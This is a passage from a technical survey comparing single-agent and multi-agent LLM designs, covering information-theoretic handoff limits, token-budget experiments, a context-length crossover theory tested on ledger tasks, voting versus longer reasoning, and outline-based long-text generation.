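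The managed Devins also write code in parallel, so the single-writer rule now has an exception when a manager keeps the decisions together. Yan says this took a lot of work, because managers gave overly detailed instructions when they knew little about the code, and assumed that their workers knew things they had never been told.

### A message cannot add information

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) supports the worry about lost details with a proof. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory by which processing data cannot make it more informative about something else.

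Let Y be the correct answer to a question and C the full context of a single agent, including its reasoning so far. In a split system, a worker writes a message M from C, and the next call sees M instead of C. Chance may affect the wording of M, but M depends on the answer only through C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y, and the inequality is

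I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

The result for error rates follows in four steps.

1. Take the best possible rule for guessing the answer from the message.
2. An agent with the full context can write such a message itself, in the same way as the worker.
3. It can then apply the rule to its own message, and it will be right exactly as often.
4. The lowest error rate achievable from the full context is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from the message. It may be lower, because the agent can also use details that the message leaves out.

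Suppose the town can afford 10, 20, 30 or 40 buses, all equally likely at first, and the price documents show which number is correct. The documents carry two bits of information about the answer. A worker that reports only that the town can afford more than 20 passes on one bit, and the best guess from that report is right half the time. A worker that reports the exact number passes on both bits, and the next call can answer as accurately as a call that reads the documents, which is the most any report allows.

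Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a broader version. It covers any network of calls without loops, even if the workers start with different private material. No such network can do better than one ideal decision-maker who sees everything that entered the network from outside, however many messages its members exchange. They also show that the loss from passing on a message instead of the full context equals the average gap between the probabilities an ideal reader would assign to the answers after seeing the full context and after seeing only the message. With the usual logarithmic scoring of probabilities, the losses from successive handoffs add up.

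The theorem holds only when no new information comes in. When a worker runs a program, searches the web or opens a file, it adds an outside signal that can lower the best achievable error, which rereading the same message cannot do. Ao and colleagues illustrated this by asking gpt-4.1-mini four-option questions about 200 invented entities. It answered 24.3% correctly without lookup, about the rate expected from guessing, and 82.7% when it could look the entities up.

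Their later scheduling experiment separates the effect of checking a plan from the effect of fetching more information. Across eight service schedules, a planner working from short reports got five right. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, and the planner's choices were already the best those reports allowed. A reviewer that could open the underlying records got all eight right, opening 2.25 records on average. The sample is small, but the result is what the theorem predicts.

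Their relay test shows how much damage a very poor handoff can do, but it is less informative about ordinary task trees. Its later agents never saw the question, whereas a typical leaf prompt includes the whole task. On 200 multiple-choice exam questions, gpt-4.1-mini scored 90.7% in a single call. In the relay, the first agent wrote two or three paragraphs of analysis without answering, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. Accuracy fell to 43.5% with three agents and 22.5% with five, which is below random guessing. Three agents scored 75.2% when they passed on four probabilities, one per option, instead of prose.

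HiddenBench, a collection of 65 puzzles, covers a more realistic case in which each agent starts with some clues that the others lack. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a single model with all the clues answered 81% correctly, while groups that had to share them in conversation answered 30%. The agents kept repeating the clues they had in common. A rule that each agent bring up new facts and challenge the group's leading guess closed much of the gap, so a good part of the loss came from how the agents communicated.

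### What the theorem leaves out

Both proofs concern an ideal reader, who always draws the best possible conclusion from the available information. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Ao and colleagues write a planner's error as the sum of two parts: the lowest error possible with that information, and the extra error from using it imperfectly. Without new information, splitting can't reduce the first part, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it reduces the second. All of MAKER's gains were of the second kind, since the prompt for each move already contained everything needed to find it.

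The extra error can be very large, as experiments on models' own reasoning show. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems when the researchers erased their chains of thought. The models lost this accuracy even though a chain of thought is also text generated from the model's context, so the same inequality applies and the text can't add information about the answer. For example, *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing pupils' mistakes in algebra, proves that reasoning generated from a pupil's answer alone adds no information about the misconception behind it.

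This is because real readers have limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. Mathematically, they contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, and decrypting them adds none, but nobody can use that information until someone decrypts the messages. A worker's message can likewise help the next call by containing a result that the call would otherwise have to work out. The inequality sets an upper limit and is, in the words of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), "not a method-selection theorem".

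The argument also applies less to Tran and Kiela's own split systems than it first appears to. In their main one, every worker and the call that states the final answer receive the original question, the plan and the earlier workers' outputs. An ideal reader could answer from the question alone, so it would do equally well at the end of that chain and in a single context. Strictly applied, the theorem therefore implies equal performance, and its proof doesn't involve the token budget.

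Critics of splitting acknowledge the assumption. Tran and Kiela limit their claim to a single agent that makes perfect use of its context. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result and adds that hierarchies are needed only when some constraint, chiefly the context window, keeps one call from processing all the information. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, also use the assumption to reconcile the theorem with MAKER's success. Experiments must determine whether real models come close enough to the ideal for the theorem to be a good guide.

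### One agent against five multi-call designs

Tran and Kiela tested four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require several facts in succession. The models answered from memory, without tools.

Each system had a budget of thinking tokens, meaning tokens of intermediate reasoning, without prompts or final answers. The single agent got the whole budget for one call. The other designs divided it among their workers:

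- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into ordered steps, and workers carry them out in turn.
- **Parallel sub-tasks:** a planner splits the question into independent pieces, and workers solve them at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, then criticise each other's answers.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently.

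Every design ends with a call that produces or picks the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel sub-tasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
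| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 500 tokens and above, the single agent has the highest average. At 10,000 tokens, the three designs that give every worker the whole question come within a point of it, while the two that split the question are still about three to four points behind. The experiment is therefore better evidence against splitting these questions than against using several agents.

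The near-ties also make the multi-call designs look better than they are, because systems can use less than the full budget. On FRAMES with the budget set to 10,000, Qwen3 as a single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average. The ensemble used 5,571 for the same score, and debate used 4,061 for a slightly lower one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main exception. On MuSiQue, debate beat the plain single agent at every budget. At 1,000 tokens it scored 44.4% against 41.3%, and Google's interface reported fewer thinking tokens for debate than for the single agent. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering, most of the gap closed at 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, but not at 1,000. Some of the published confidence intervals don't contain their own scores, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight.

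#### The smallest budget and the token counts

At 100 tokens, four of the five multi-call designs beat the single agent, some by a wide margin. Tran and Kiela discount this result because no system can reason usefully in so little space. Their detailed figures suggest another reason to discount it, at least for Gemini. On the two open models, where the program could cut the reasoning off at exactly 100 tokens, debate averaged 28% and the single agent 26%. On the two Gemini models, where it could not, the averages were 46% and 32%.

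Google treats the thinking budget as a guide rather than a hard limit. On FRAMES, with the budget set to 100, the reported thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 84 for the single agent, 281 for the sequential design and 317 for debate. The sequential design scored 65.4%, compared with 36.8% for the single agent, but used more than three times as many thinking tokens. The multi-call designs probably exceeded the budget because dividing it among several calls left each call with less than the minimum the model uses.

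At large budgets the counts are unreliable in another way. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported count was 1,687 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question, but the visible reasoning text came to only about 359. The visible text stopped growing at around 350 tokens, however large the budget was. The sequential design produced more visible text than the single agent at the same setting because it made several calls. Tran and Kiela conclude that they could match only the budgets they requested. The results for the open models are therefore more reliable.

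The pattern held on a newer model. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 49.1% of the MuSiQue questions as a single agent and 48.9% in the sequential design. For strong models, then, splitting such questions took more calls and didn't improve results, though it did little harm.

#### Where each system goes wrong

The single agent and the sequential design often get different questions right, which average scores don't show. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly with both designs, 124 only as a single agent and 72 only in the sequential design. The sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. When only the sequential design succeeded, the single agent had usually explored too little, and when only the single agent succeeded, the sequential design had often drifted away from the question.

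In 23 of those 124 failures, nearly a fifth, the right answer appeared in the workers' reasoning but not in the final output, which looks like handoff loss. In 9 of the 72 cases that only the single agent got wrong, it had also found the right answer and then dropped it.

#### Corrupted reasoning

Because the proof assumes perfect use of context, Tran and Kiela predicted that splitting would match a single agent when the context gets worse. They tested this with Qwen3 on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens. The model wrote its reasoning, a program damaged that text, and the model answered from the damaged version. Without damage, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential design 22.9%.

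| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% replaced | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% replaced | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70% masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences inserted | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The order reverses under heavy replacement and, by about a point, under heavy masking, but not under heavy deletion or when the program inserts distracting sentences. The sequential design may hold up better because the damage affects only each worker's private reasoning, while the question and the messages between workers stay intact.

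This result supports the prediction, but the experiment is a poor stand-in for a long task. Real contexts fill up with old results, dead ends and the model's own mistakes, not random tokens. The closest condition in the experiment, adding irrelevant sentences, barely hurt the single agent's performance.

### One model in every role

If workers run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, one model could take on each role in turn within a single conversation. Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*. Their program appends each role's instructions to the conversation, and the model replies with the full history in its context. With caching, the model doesn't have to reprocess that history at each step.

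They prove that the single conversation produces the same transcripts with the same probabilities as the separate workers, under three conditions. Tools must always return the same result for the same input. The choice of the next role must depend only on the visible history and the tools' outputs. The model must pick its words by a fixed rule or with the same random draws in both systems. The proof is short because the same model receives the same text at each step in both systems.

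In the experiments, GPT-4o mini carried out workflows that a stronger model had designed for six sets of problems in coding, mathematics and question answering. Some of the workflows came from AFlow, an existing design method, and others from OneFlow, the researchers' own method, which was also meant to keep costs down. The table shows their average scores across the six sets and their total costs.

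| Workflow | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| AFlow, separate calls | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate calls | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 79.4 | $1.71 |

The single conversation roughly matched the separate calls, although AFlow's score on questions that combine facts from several documents fell from 72.1 to 68.4. The savings are less certain, because Xu and colleagues calculated the costs for GPT-4o mini as if rereading the history were free, whereas OpenAI charges a reduced rate for it. When they ran the open model Qwen-3 8B on their own servers, one conversation took about as long as separate calls and used around 40% more input tokens because of the longer history.

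A single call with chain-of-thought prompting averaged 75.3 on the same six sets, below all four versions of the workflows. So dividing the work into steps still helped, but giving each step to a separate worker added nothing. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports a similar result for specialised roles. In a framework called DyLAN, agents with the generic role of assistant scored 54.4% and task-specific experts scored 53.4%. The paper attributes the framework's gains to extra compute.

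A single conversation with one model can't replace workers that run on different models. Xu and colleagues tested an automatically designed workflow that mixed GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and on most of the test sets it did no better than the best single-model workflow. They regard this as a pilot study and expect that well-designed mixtures can do better.

Their proof also covers only workers that see the whole history. A task tree usually hides most of the history from each call to keep its context short, so the separate calls no longer start from the same text as the single conversation. The longest conversations the researchers measured on Qwen-3 8B averaged about 3,300 input tokens, so their tests show little about tasks long enough for a single context to become a problem.

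## The case that it depends on the length of the task

A third group of researchers thinks much of the dispute comes from studying tasks of very different lengths. They argue that a single agent does better on a short task because every handoff risks losing information. But an agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, so on a long enough task handoffs do less harm than a full context.

Anchan and Sen turned this argument into a theory in October 2026. The theory uses a few measurable quantities to calculate the task length at which splitting becomes worthwhile. They then tested it on a bookkeeping task.

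### Long contexts against handoffs

The theory treats a task as a chain of L steps, each of them one model call, and the task succeeds only if every step does. A step fails with probability ε, which depends on the context load c (the number of tokens the model has before it) and on the thinking budget, which is the same per step in both systems. Because multiplying many success probabilities is awkward, the theory converts each one into a log-loss,

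g = -ln(1 - ε),

and adds the log-losses up. For small failure rates, g and ε are nearly equal, so a step that fails 1% of the time has a log-loss of about 0.01. A total log-loss of G means a success probability of e^(-G).

The single agent starts from a task statement of c₀ tokens, and each step adds k tokens of new material, such as the output of a tool. Its load at step t is therefore c₀ + kt. In the split system, each worker takes m steps in its own conversation and then writes a summary of s tokens for the next worker. For every worker after the first, the load at its i-th step is c₀ + s + ki, however far the task has progressed.

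The last quantity is the handoff loss h, the extra log-loss that each handoff causes. Measuring it requires running the same stretch of work twice, once from the summary and once from the full history. The longer context raises the log-loss of the full-history run, which hides part of what the summary lost. The theory therefore defines h as the difference in log-loss between the two runs plus the effect of the longer context.

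If the failure rate doesn't depend on context load, every step has the same log-loss, g, in both systems. The single agent's total over L steps is L × g, and the split system's total is L × g plus h for every handoff. The single agent is therefore more reliable at every task length, or equally reliable if the handoffs lose nothing. Tran and Kiela reached the same conclusion assuming that an agent makes perfect use of its context, which amounts to a constant failure rate.

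Now suppose that the log-loss rises by λ for every token of context, so g = g₀ + λc, and that each worker takes one step. At step t, the single agent's context is k(t - 1) - s tokens longer than the worker's, which adds λ(k(t - 1) - s) to its log-loss. The split system instead pays h at every step after the first. Adding up the differences over steps 2 to L gives the split system's total advantage:

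(L - 1) × (λkL/2 - λs - h).

The first factor is the number of handoffs. The second is negative for short tasks and grows steadily with L, so it changes sign once, at

L = 2(h + λs) / (λk).

Splitting wins on every task longer than that, and by a growing margin.

If a curve rises and then levels off, workers that take one step each may never win, because the saving on a single step never reaches h. Workers that take several steps can still win, because each handoff then yields a saving on several steps. Anchan and Sen give an example curve on which one-step workers lose at every task length, while five-step workers win on every task of 12 steps or more.

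### A worked ledger

Anchan and Sen's running example is an agent that reconciles a list of transactions, one per step. The task statement has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds k = 400 tokens, a summary has s = 300 tokens, and each handoff loses h = 0.02. The log-loss per step is g = 0.002 + 0.000005c, where c is the number of tokens in context. They chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them. With these values, the single agent fails on about 1% of steps at the start, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth.

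The formula gives a crossover of 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5, so a chain of workers that hand off after every transaction does better at 22 or more transactions.

Handing off that often is wasteful, though. With m steps per worker, the handoff loss is spread over m steps, which costs h/m per step. The worker's own context grows in the meantime and costs about λkm/2 per step on average. The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, which on a long task happens at

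m = √(2h / (λk)) = √(0.04 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5.

Voting favoured small pieces because runs rarely agree on a long one. This calculation involves no voting, and the best size is still four or five steps, well short of the whole task. The table gives the chance that every step succeeds under these values.

| Transactions | Single agent | One step per worker | Five steps per worker |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
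| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 21 | 54.4% | 53.8% | 69% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16% |

The 22-step crossover thus applies only to workers that hand off after every step. When each worker handles four steps, splitting the task already does better on a ledger of eight transactions, though by less than a percentage point.

Both numbers also depend on the language model, so they have to be recalculated for each one. If the model's log-loss rose half as fast with context, the one-step crossover would move from 22 to 42 and the best size from 4.5 steps to about 6.3. If each handoff lost 0.05 instead of 0.02, the crossover would be at 52.

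On very long tasks, handoff loss limits the chance of success to at most e^(-(L - 1)h), however reliable the individual steps are. For a chain of a million one-step workers to succeed even half the time, h has to be below about 0.0000007. MAKER could meet that condition because each handoff included the complete position of the disks, and no summary of an open-ended task can be that complete.

In this theory, even a single agent counts as a split system if it clears its context between sub-tasks and keeps a summary. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates how many input tokens such pruning would save. It replays recorded agent sessions, giving each call only the history it depends on. This cut input tokens by 8% on the shortest task and by 33% on the longest, because long sessions accumulate more independent threads of work.

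### Which failures grow with context

The argument depends on the curve rising, so Anchan and Sen first measured it on its own. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, 100 arithmetic word problems with six operations each. The instructions at the top of the prompt asked for a final line with the answer in a fixed format. They placed irrelevant prose without digits between the instructions and the problem, and ran every problem twice at each of five lengths.

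| Context, tokens | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

The arithmetic stayed accurate over 63,000 tokens, but the model increasingly failed to follow the required format. At the longest setting, 51 responses omitted the answer line, though 47 of them still gave the right number. A program that reads only the answer line would have rejected all 51.

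The same thousand calls support either the single agent or the split, depending on what counts as a failure. If only the number has to be right, a fresh context can't improve anything. If the format has to be right too, the failure rate is 5.5% at the two shortest lengths, 10% at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and almost 30% at 63,000. When failures rise steeply only past a certain length, a handoff before that length helps little, so each worker should take as many steps as fit below it. The data locate that length only roughly. Anchan and Sen also suggest repeating the format instruction next to the question, which would take much less compute than splitting, but they did not test it.

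Irrelevant text also had little effect on a larger model's accuracy. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) put unrelated code files in front of each of 167 programming problems and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model solved 62.2% of the problems without the files and 63.2% with about 32,000 tokens of them.

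### Testing the prediction on real ledgers

Irrelevant padding is an easy test because the model can ignore it. In the main experiment, every step depends on what came before. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000. Its entries include deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and holds, which set an amount aside. Other entries release a hold or reverse a transaction from three to twelve steps earlier and give only its identifier, so the model has to find the amount in its context. Each entry is about 400 tokens long, most of it administrative filler.

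The single agent, again gpt-oss-20b, processed the ledger in one conversation, with one call per transaction. In the split system, each worker handled five transactions in a fresh conversation and then wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems processed the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths, with at most 512 generated tokens per step.

This time the single agent's error rate rose steeply as its context grew. It got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens, 11% at 8,000 to 10,000, and 71% above 36,000.

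To measure the handoff loss, Anchan and Sen ran twelve transactions and then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The notes averaged 183 tokens, and the loss was 0.036 per handoff after correcting for length. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from -0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with no loss. From the curve and the handoff loss, they calculated a crossover at about 10 transactions and a best size of 4.8 steps per worker, close to the five they had already chosen.

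The split system did better at all three lengths:

| Transactions | Final balance right, single agent | Final balance right, split | Tokens generated per ledger, single agent | Tokens generated per ledger, split |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The generated tokens include the handoff notes, which account for most of the split system's extra output. At 20 transactions the split system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, so its lead there was not achieved at equal compute, and the lead is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). At 100 transactions the two generated almost the same number of tokens, because the single agent's reasoning grew longer as its context grew. The single agent also processed far more input, about 2.0 million tokens per ledger compared with 0.2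 million, because every call included the whole history.

Not every split system reduces input this way. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) describes the usual tradeoff as a higher total token count in return for a lower peak context length, because the main agent has to repeat information in each helper's prompt. The ledger workers needed only a short note, so their total token counts were lower too.

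The theory also predicted success rates for a version of the task that leaves out the fees. Once a balance is wrong, every later percentage fee is wrong too, even if the model calculates it correctly, so a wrong fee is weak evidence of an error at that step. Success means that every non-fee transaction was right and every note passed on the balance unchanged.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
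|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Every prediction is within nine percentage points of the measured result. The inputs came only from single-agent runs and the separate handoff test, so the match is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards would be. But Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete, so this is a weaker test than a forecast made in advance.

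The most important limit is that all three ledger lengths lie beyond the predicted crossover. The experiment confirms which system wins on long ledgers, but it doesn't show the other half of the claim, that the single agent wins on short ones. The crossover is also uncertain, with an estimated range of 6 to 27 transactions, so the 20-transaction ledgers might not be past it.

The model was also small and ran at a low reasoning setting. About 5% of the single agent's calls hit the 512-token limit, compared with 0.13% of the split system's. The split system still scored higher when ledgers in which either system hit the limit were excluded, with 65% against the single agent's 49% at 20 transactions and 8% against 0% at 100. But only 12 of the 100 longest ledgers remained.

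Success was also low in absolute terms, at one long ledger in ten, which is too unreliable for real bookkeeping. Workers still failed on about 3% of their steps at short context lengths. Splitting the task does not remove those errors, so each step needs checks or votes. The workers also had unusually good notes, because the researchers knew that no entry refers back more than twelve transactions and had each worker list exactly that many. By contrast, the planner of a research report cannot know in advance which details a later section will need.

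### The length of the text or the number of steps

Longer tasks involve both more steps and a longer context, so it is hard to tell which one makes models less reliable. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the two by giving nine models the same sequences of operations in three ways. In the first, instructions arrived one per turn and the full history stayed in the context. In the second, the program shortened the history to a carried state and the most recent turns. In the third, all the operations arrived in a single prompt.

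Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history, by half with the shortened history, and by about a third with everything in one prompt. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, and warns that cutting the context to save money is likely to backfire.

That result conflicts with the simplest reading of Anchan and Sen, in which fresh contexts should help. It conflicts less with their formula, because shortening the history is also a handoff. Mittal attributes the result to the model losing its own earlier reasoning when the program removed it, which corresponds to a large h at every turn in the formula. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, also date from 2024, and the sequences had at most 32 steps.

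*ProgramDistill* (2026) gives similar evidence from software tasks in which agents make a series of dependent repairs. Context length grew mostly up to a depth of four, but success kept falling beyond that. Success also fell with depth among runs with similar context lengths. Dependent repairs get harder to combine as they accumulate, and starting with a fresh context doesn't remove the dependencies between them.

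The steep ledger curve probably reflects a mix of these causes. Sinha and colleagues showed that a model's own earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, and Anchan and Sen acknowledge that their curve measures this effect together with length. The mix may not matter much when choosing between systems, since a worker with a fresh context sees neither the long text nor the earlier mistakes, though it still inherits any wrong balance in the note. If the difficulty lies in the chain of dependencies itself, the formula will overestimate the benefit of splitting.

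### Several samples or one longer run

So far each step has had one attempt. The same theory also covers a single step on which a program can either take a majority vote over N samples or give one call N times the thinking budget. Each option has an error floor, which is the error rate that remains however much compute it gets. For one long call, the floor comes from facts the model lacks and questions it always misreads. For a vote, it is the share of cases that the model usually gets wrong. With enough compute, the option with the lower floor makes fewer errors, provided that a single sample is right more often than not on average.

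In Anchan and Sen's example, a single sample fails 16.1% of the time, and a call with unlimited thinking still fails 8% of the time. In their simplest model of correlated errors, all samples share one outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent, so voting cannot fail less often than ρ times the failure rate of a single sample. At ρ = 0.2 this floor is 3.2%, and voting is more reliable. A vote over five samples fails 5.8% of the time, compared with 8.1% for one call with five times the budget. At ρ = 0.5 the floor is just above 8%, and the longer call is more reliable.

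The correlation between samples sets only an upper limit on the floor, because the same average correlation can come from a few very hard cases or many moderately hard ones. With a 5.5% failure rate and a correlation of 0.12, the floor is at most 3.1% of cases. Voting with enough samples will therefore fail less often than longer thinking if the longer call's own floor is above 3.1%. Anchan and Sen have not measured the longer call's floor for any model.

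Experiments disagree on whether independent attempts work better than a chain of attempts, each made with the earlier ones in the context. Gu and colleagues found that independent attempts did better on competition mathematics and programming. A padding test ruled out context length as the main cause. The later attempts in a chain were often near copies of the earlier ones, and the models thought far less before writing them. The chains therefore used fewer thinking tokens, so the comparison is between equal numbers of attempts, not equal amounts of compute. When the researchers supplied error messages from the hidden tests, which a real user wouldn't have, the chains caught up with the independent attempts for two of the three models.

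Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, matched the token budgets and found the opposite. Chains of attempts beat independent votes in 43 of 45 comparisons across five open models. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on 30 competition problems with six attempts, where chains scored 76.7% and voting scored 30.0%. A likely reason is that each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, and a hard problem can need more. A chain can continue from where the last attempt stopped, while an independent run starts over. A voting accuracy of 30% also suggests that most single samples were wrong, and the theory doesn't guarantee that voting helps in that case.

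Forcing a model to think for longer can also lower its accuracy. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) kept small models reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. The smallest model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Using the same 16,000 tokens for independent runs and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by about ten points over ordinary thinking. These results contradict Anchan and Sen's assumption that a larger budget never makes a step worse, although current reasoning models are much larger and determine when to stop.

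The results fit together if extra tokens help more in the same run until it has enough to finish its reasoning, and help more in additional runs after that. Tasks that require tracking a state over many turns seem to need the longer run most. On the adding task of Sinha and colleagues, voting did worse than written-out reasoning and also worse than a larger model that answered directly.

### When joining results level by level helps

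Anchan and Sen's workers form a chain, whereas a task tree combines results level by level. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, published in January 2026, analyzes how reliability changes from one level to the next. Its trees answer a yes-or-no question. Each leaf call votes, each merge call takes the majority of b votes and passes the result up, and the call at the top gives the answer.

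The theory measures reliability by the bias, which is twice the chance of being right minus one. A coin toss has a bias of 0, and a call that is right 60% of the time has a bias of 0.2. Three things change the bias at each level. The majority vote increases it, by a factor a that is 1.5 for three weak votes and 1.875 for five. Correlated errors cancel part of that gain. Misread messages reduce the bias by a factor γ, which is 0.9 if the merge call misreads one message in twenty and 0.6 if it misreads one in five. For weak votes, the combined gain per level is

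α = γ × (ρ + (1 - ρ) × a),

where ρ is the correlation between the votes that enter the same merge.

If α is above 1, even a slight advantage over guessing grows with each level. If α is 1 or less, accuracy falls towards chance with each level. The table shows both cases for leaves that are right 60% of the time and merges of five.

| Levels of merging | Leaf calls | Independent errors, perfect messages (α = 1.875) | Correlation 0.4, one message in five misread (α = 0.915) |
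|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 68.3% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 25 | 81.3% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 125 | 95.2% | 57.5% |

In the last column, 125 leaf calls and 31 merge calls do worse than one leaf call.

Accuracy also levels off in a tree with α above 1. With merges of five, a correlation of 0.2 and one message in twenty misread, it levels off at about 98.6%, so answers that are right 99% of the time at the leaves would become less accurate as they were merged. The remaining ways to raise accuracy past this ceiling are longer messages, which merge calls misread less often, and workers whose errors are less alike.

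A tree should be compared with one stronger call that uses the same compute, because growth in the tree's bias alone doesn't justify using it. The theory assumes that a single call's bias grows as a power β of its compute, and shows that the tree's bias grows at most as the square root of the number of leaves. Quadrupling the leaves at most doubles the bias, and the increase is only about 44% with a correlation of 0.2 and one message in twenty misread. If β is one half or more, the bias of a tree of this kind can't grow faster than the single call's. If β is smaller, the tree can outperform the single call, but only above a certain budget and before its bias reaches its ceiling.

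Under this theory, extra levels are justified only when the messages don't fit into one context window. GPT-6 Astra's window would hold about 2,100 messages of 500 tokens each, so the sixteen pieces of the bus report need only one level of merging. Smaller merges could still be better if performance declines as the context grows, but the theory assumes no decline below the window's limit.

The theory has been tested only on simulated votes, which confirm the mathematics but involve no language model. It also describes calls that all answer the same question, so it suits a tree of checks or judgments better than a report. The merge calls in the bus report join sections on prices, charging and air quality, so if the section on charging is wrong, no other votes on charging can correct it.

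## Does splitting the work produce better long texts?

Two good sections on charging buses may not share a single sentence, so a program can't check them by voting, which is how MAKER checked moves. Studies have to compare whole texts instead, and most use other language models to do it.

Splitting clearly helps when one call can't produce the requested length. In early 2025, most models couldn't write a few thousand words in one call. Models in 2026 can write 10,000 words or more. At that length splitting helps less, and how much it helps depends on what the tree passes from one call to the next.

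### What an outline is for

Systems for long texts usually build a task tree like the one for the bus report. The planner's outline gives each section a word count and a few sentences describing its content. The leaf prompts usually contain the outline and either the earlier text or a summary of it. Re3 (2022) and DOC (2023) are early versions for stories. In 2021, OpenAI researchers used such a tree in reverse to summarise books, first summarising passages and then summarising those summaries.

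The method targets three faults. A model may stop short of the requested length. When Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval*, asked a range of models for more than 4,000 words, most wrote less than 40% of the requested length. A model may also repeat itself, or drift from the brief by dropping a required point or contradicting an earlier one. With an outline, each leaf call writes only a few hundred words, each topic has one place, and each prompt restates what its piece should cover.

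According to *Planning Beyond Text* (2026), a paper on planning complex stories, when an outline is fixed in advance, inconsistencies in the early steps spread to later ones, and a rigid outline is difficult to revise.

### Planning while writing

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outlining*, tried to avoid those drawbacks with a method called Heterogeneous Recursive Planning. The program carries out each sub-task as soon as it is small enough, with no separate outlining stage, so later planner calls can use what earlier tasks produced.

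Every sub-task has one of three types. A retrieval task looks up information, on the web or in the text so far, and stores it in the system's memory. A reasoning task works on what is in memory, for example to settle the order of the argument. A composition task changes the text itself. The type determines which agent does the task and how a planner may split it. When a planner splits a composition task, the last sub-task must also be a composition task, so the split always produces text. A summarising step must follow each series of retrieval tasks.

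The program then works as follows:

1. It keeps a graph of tasks and their dependencies, which at first contains only the whole text.
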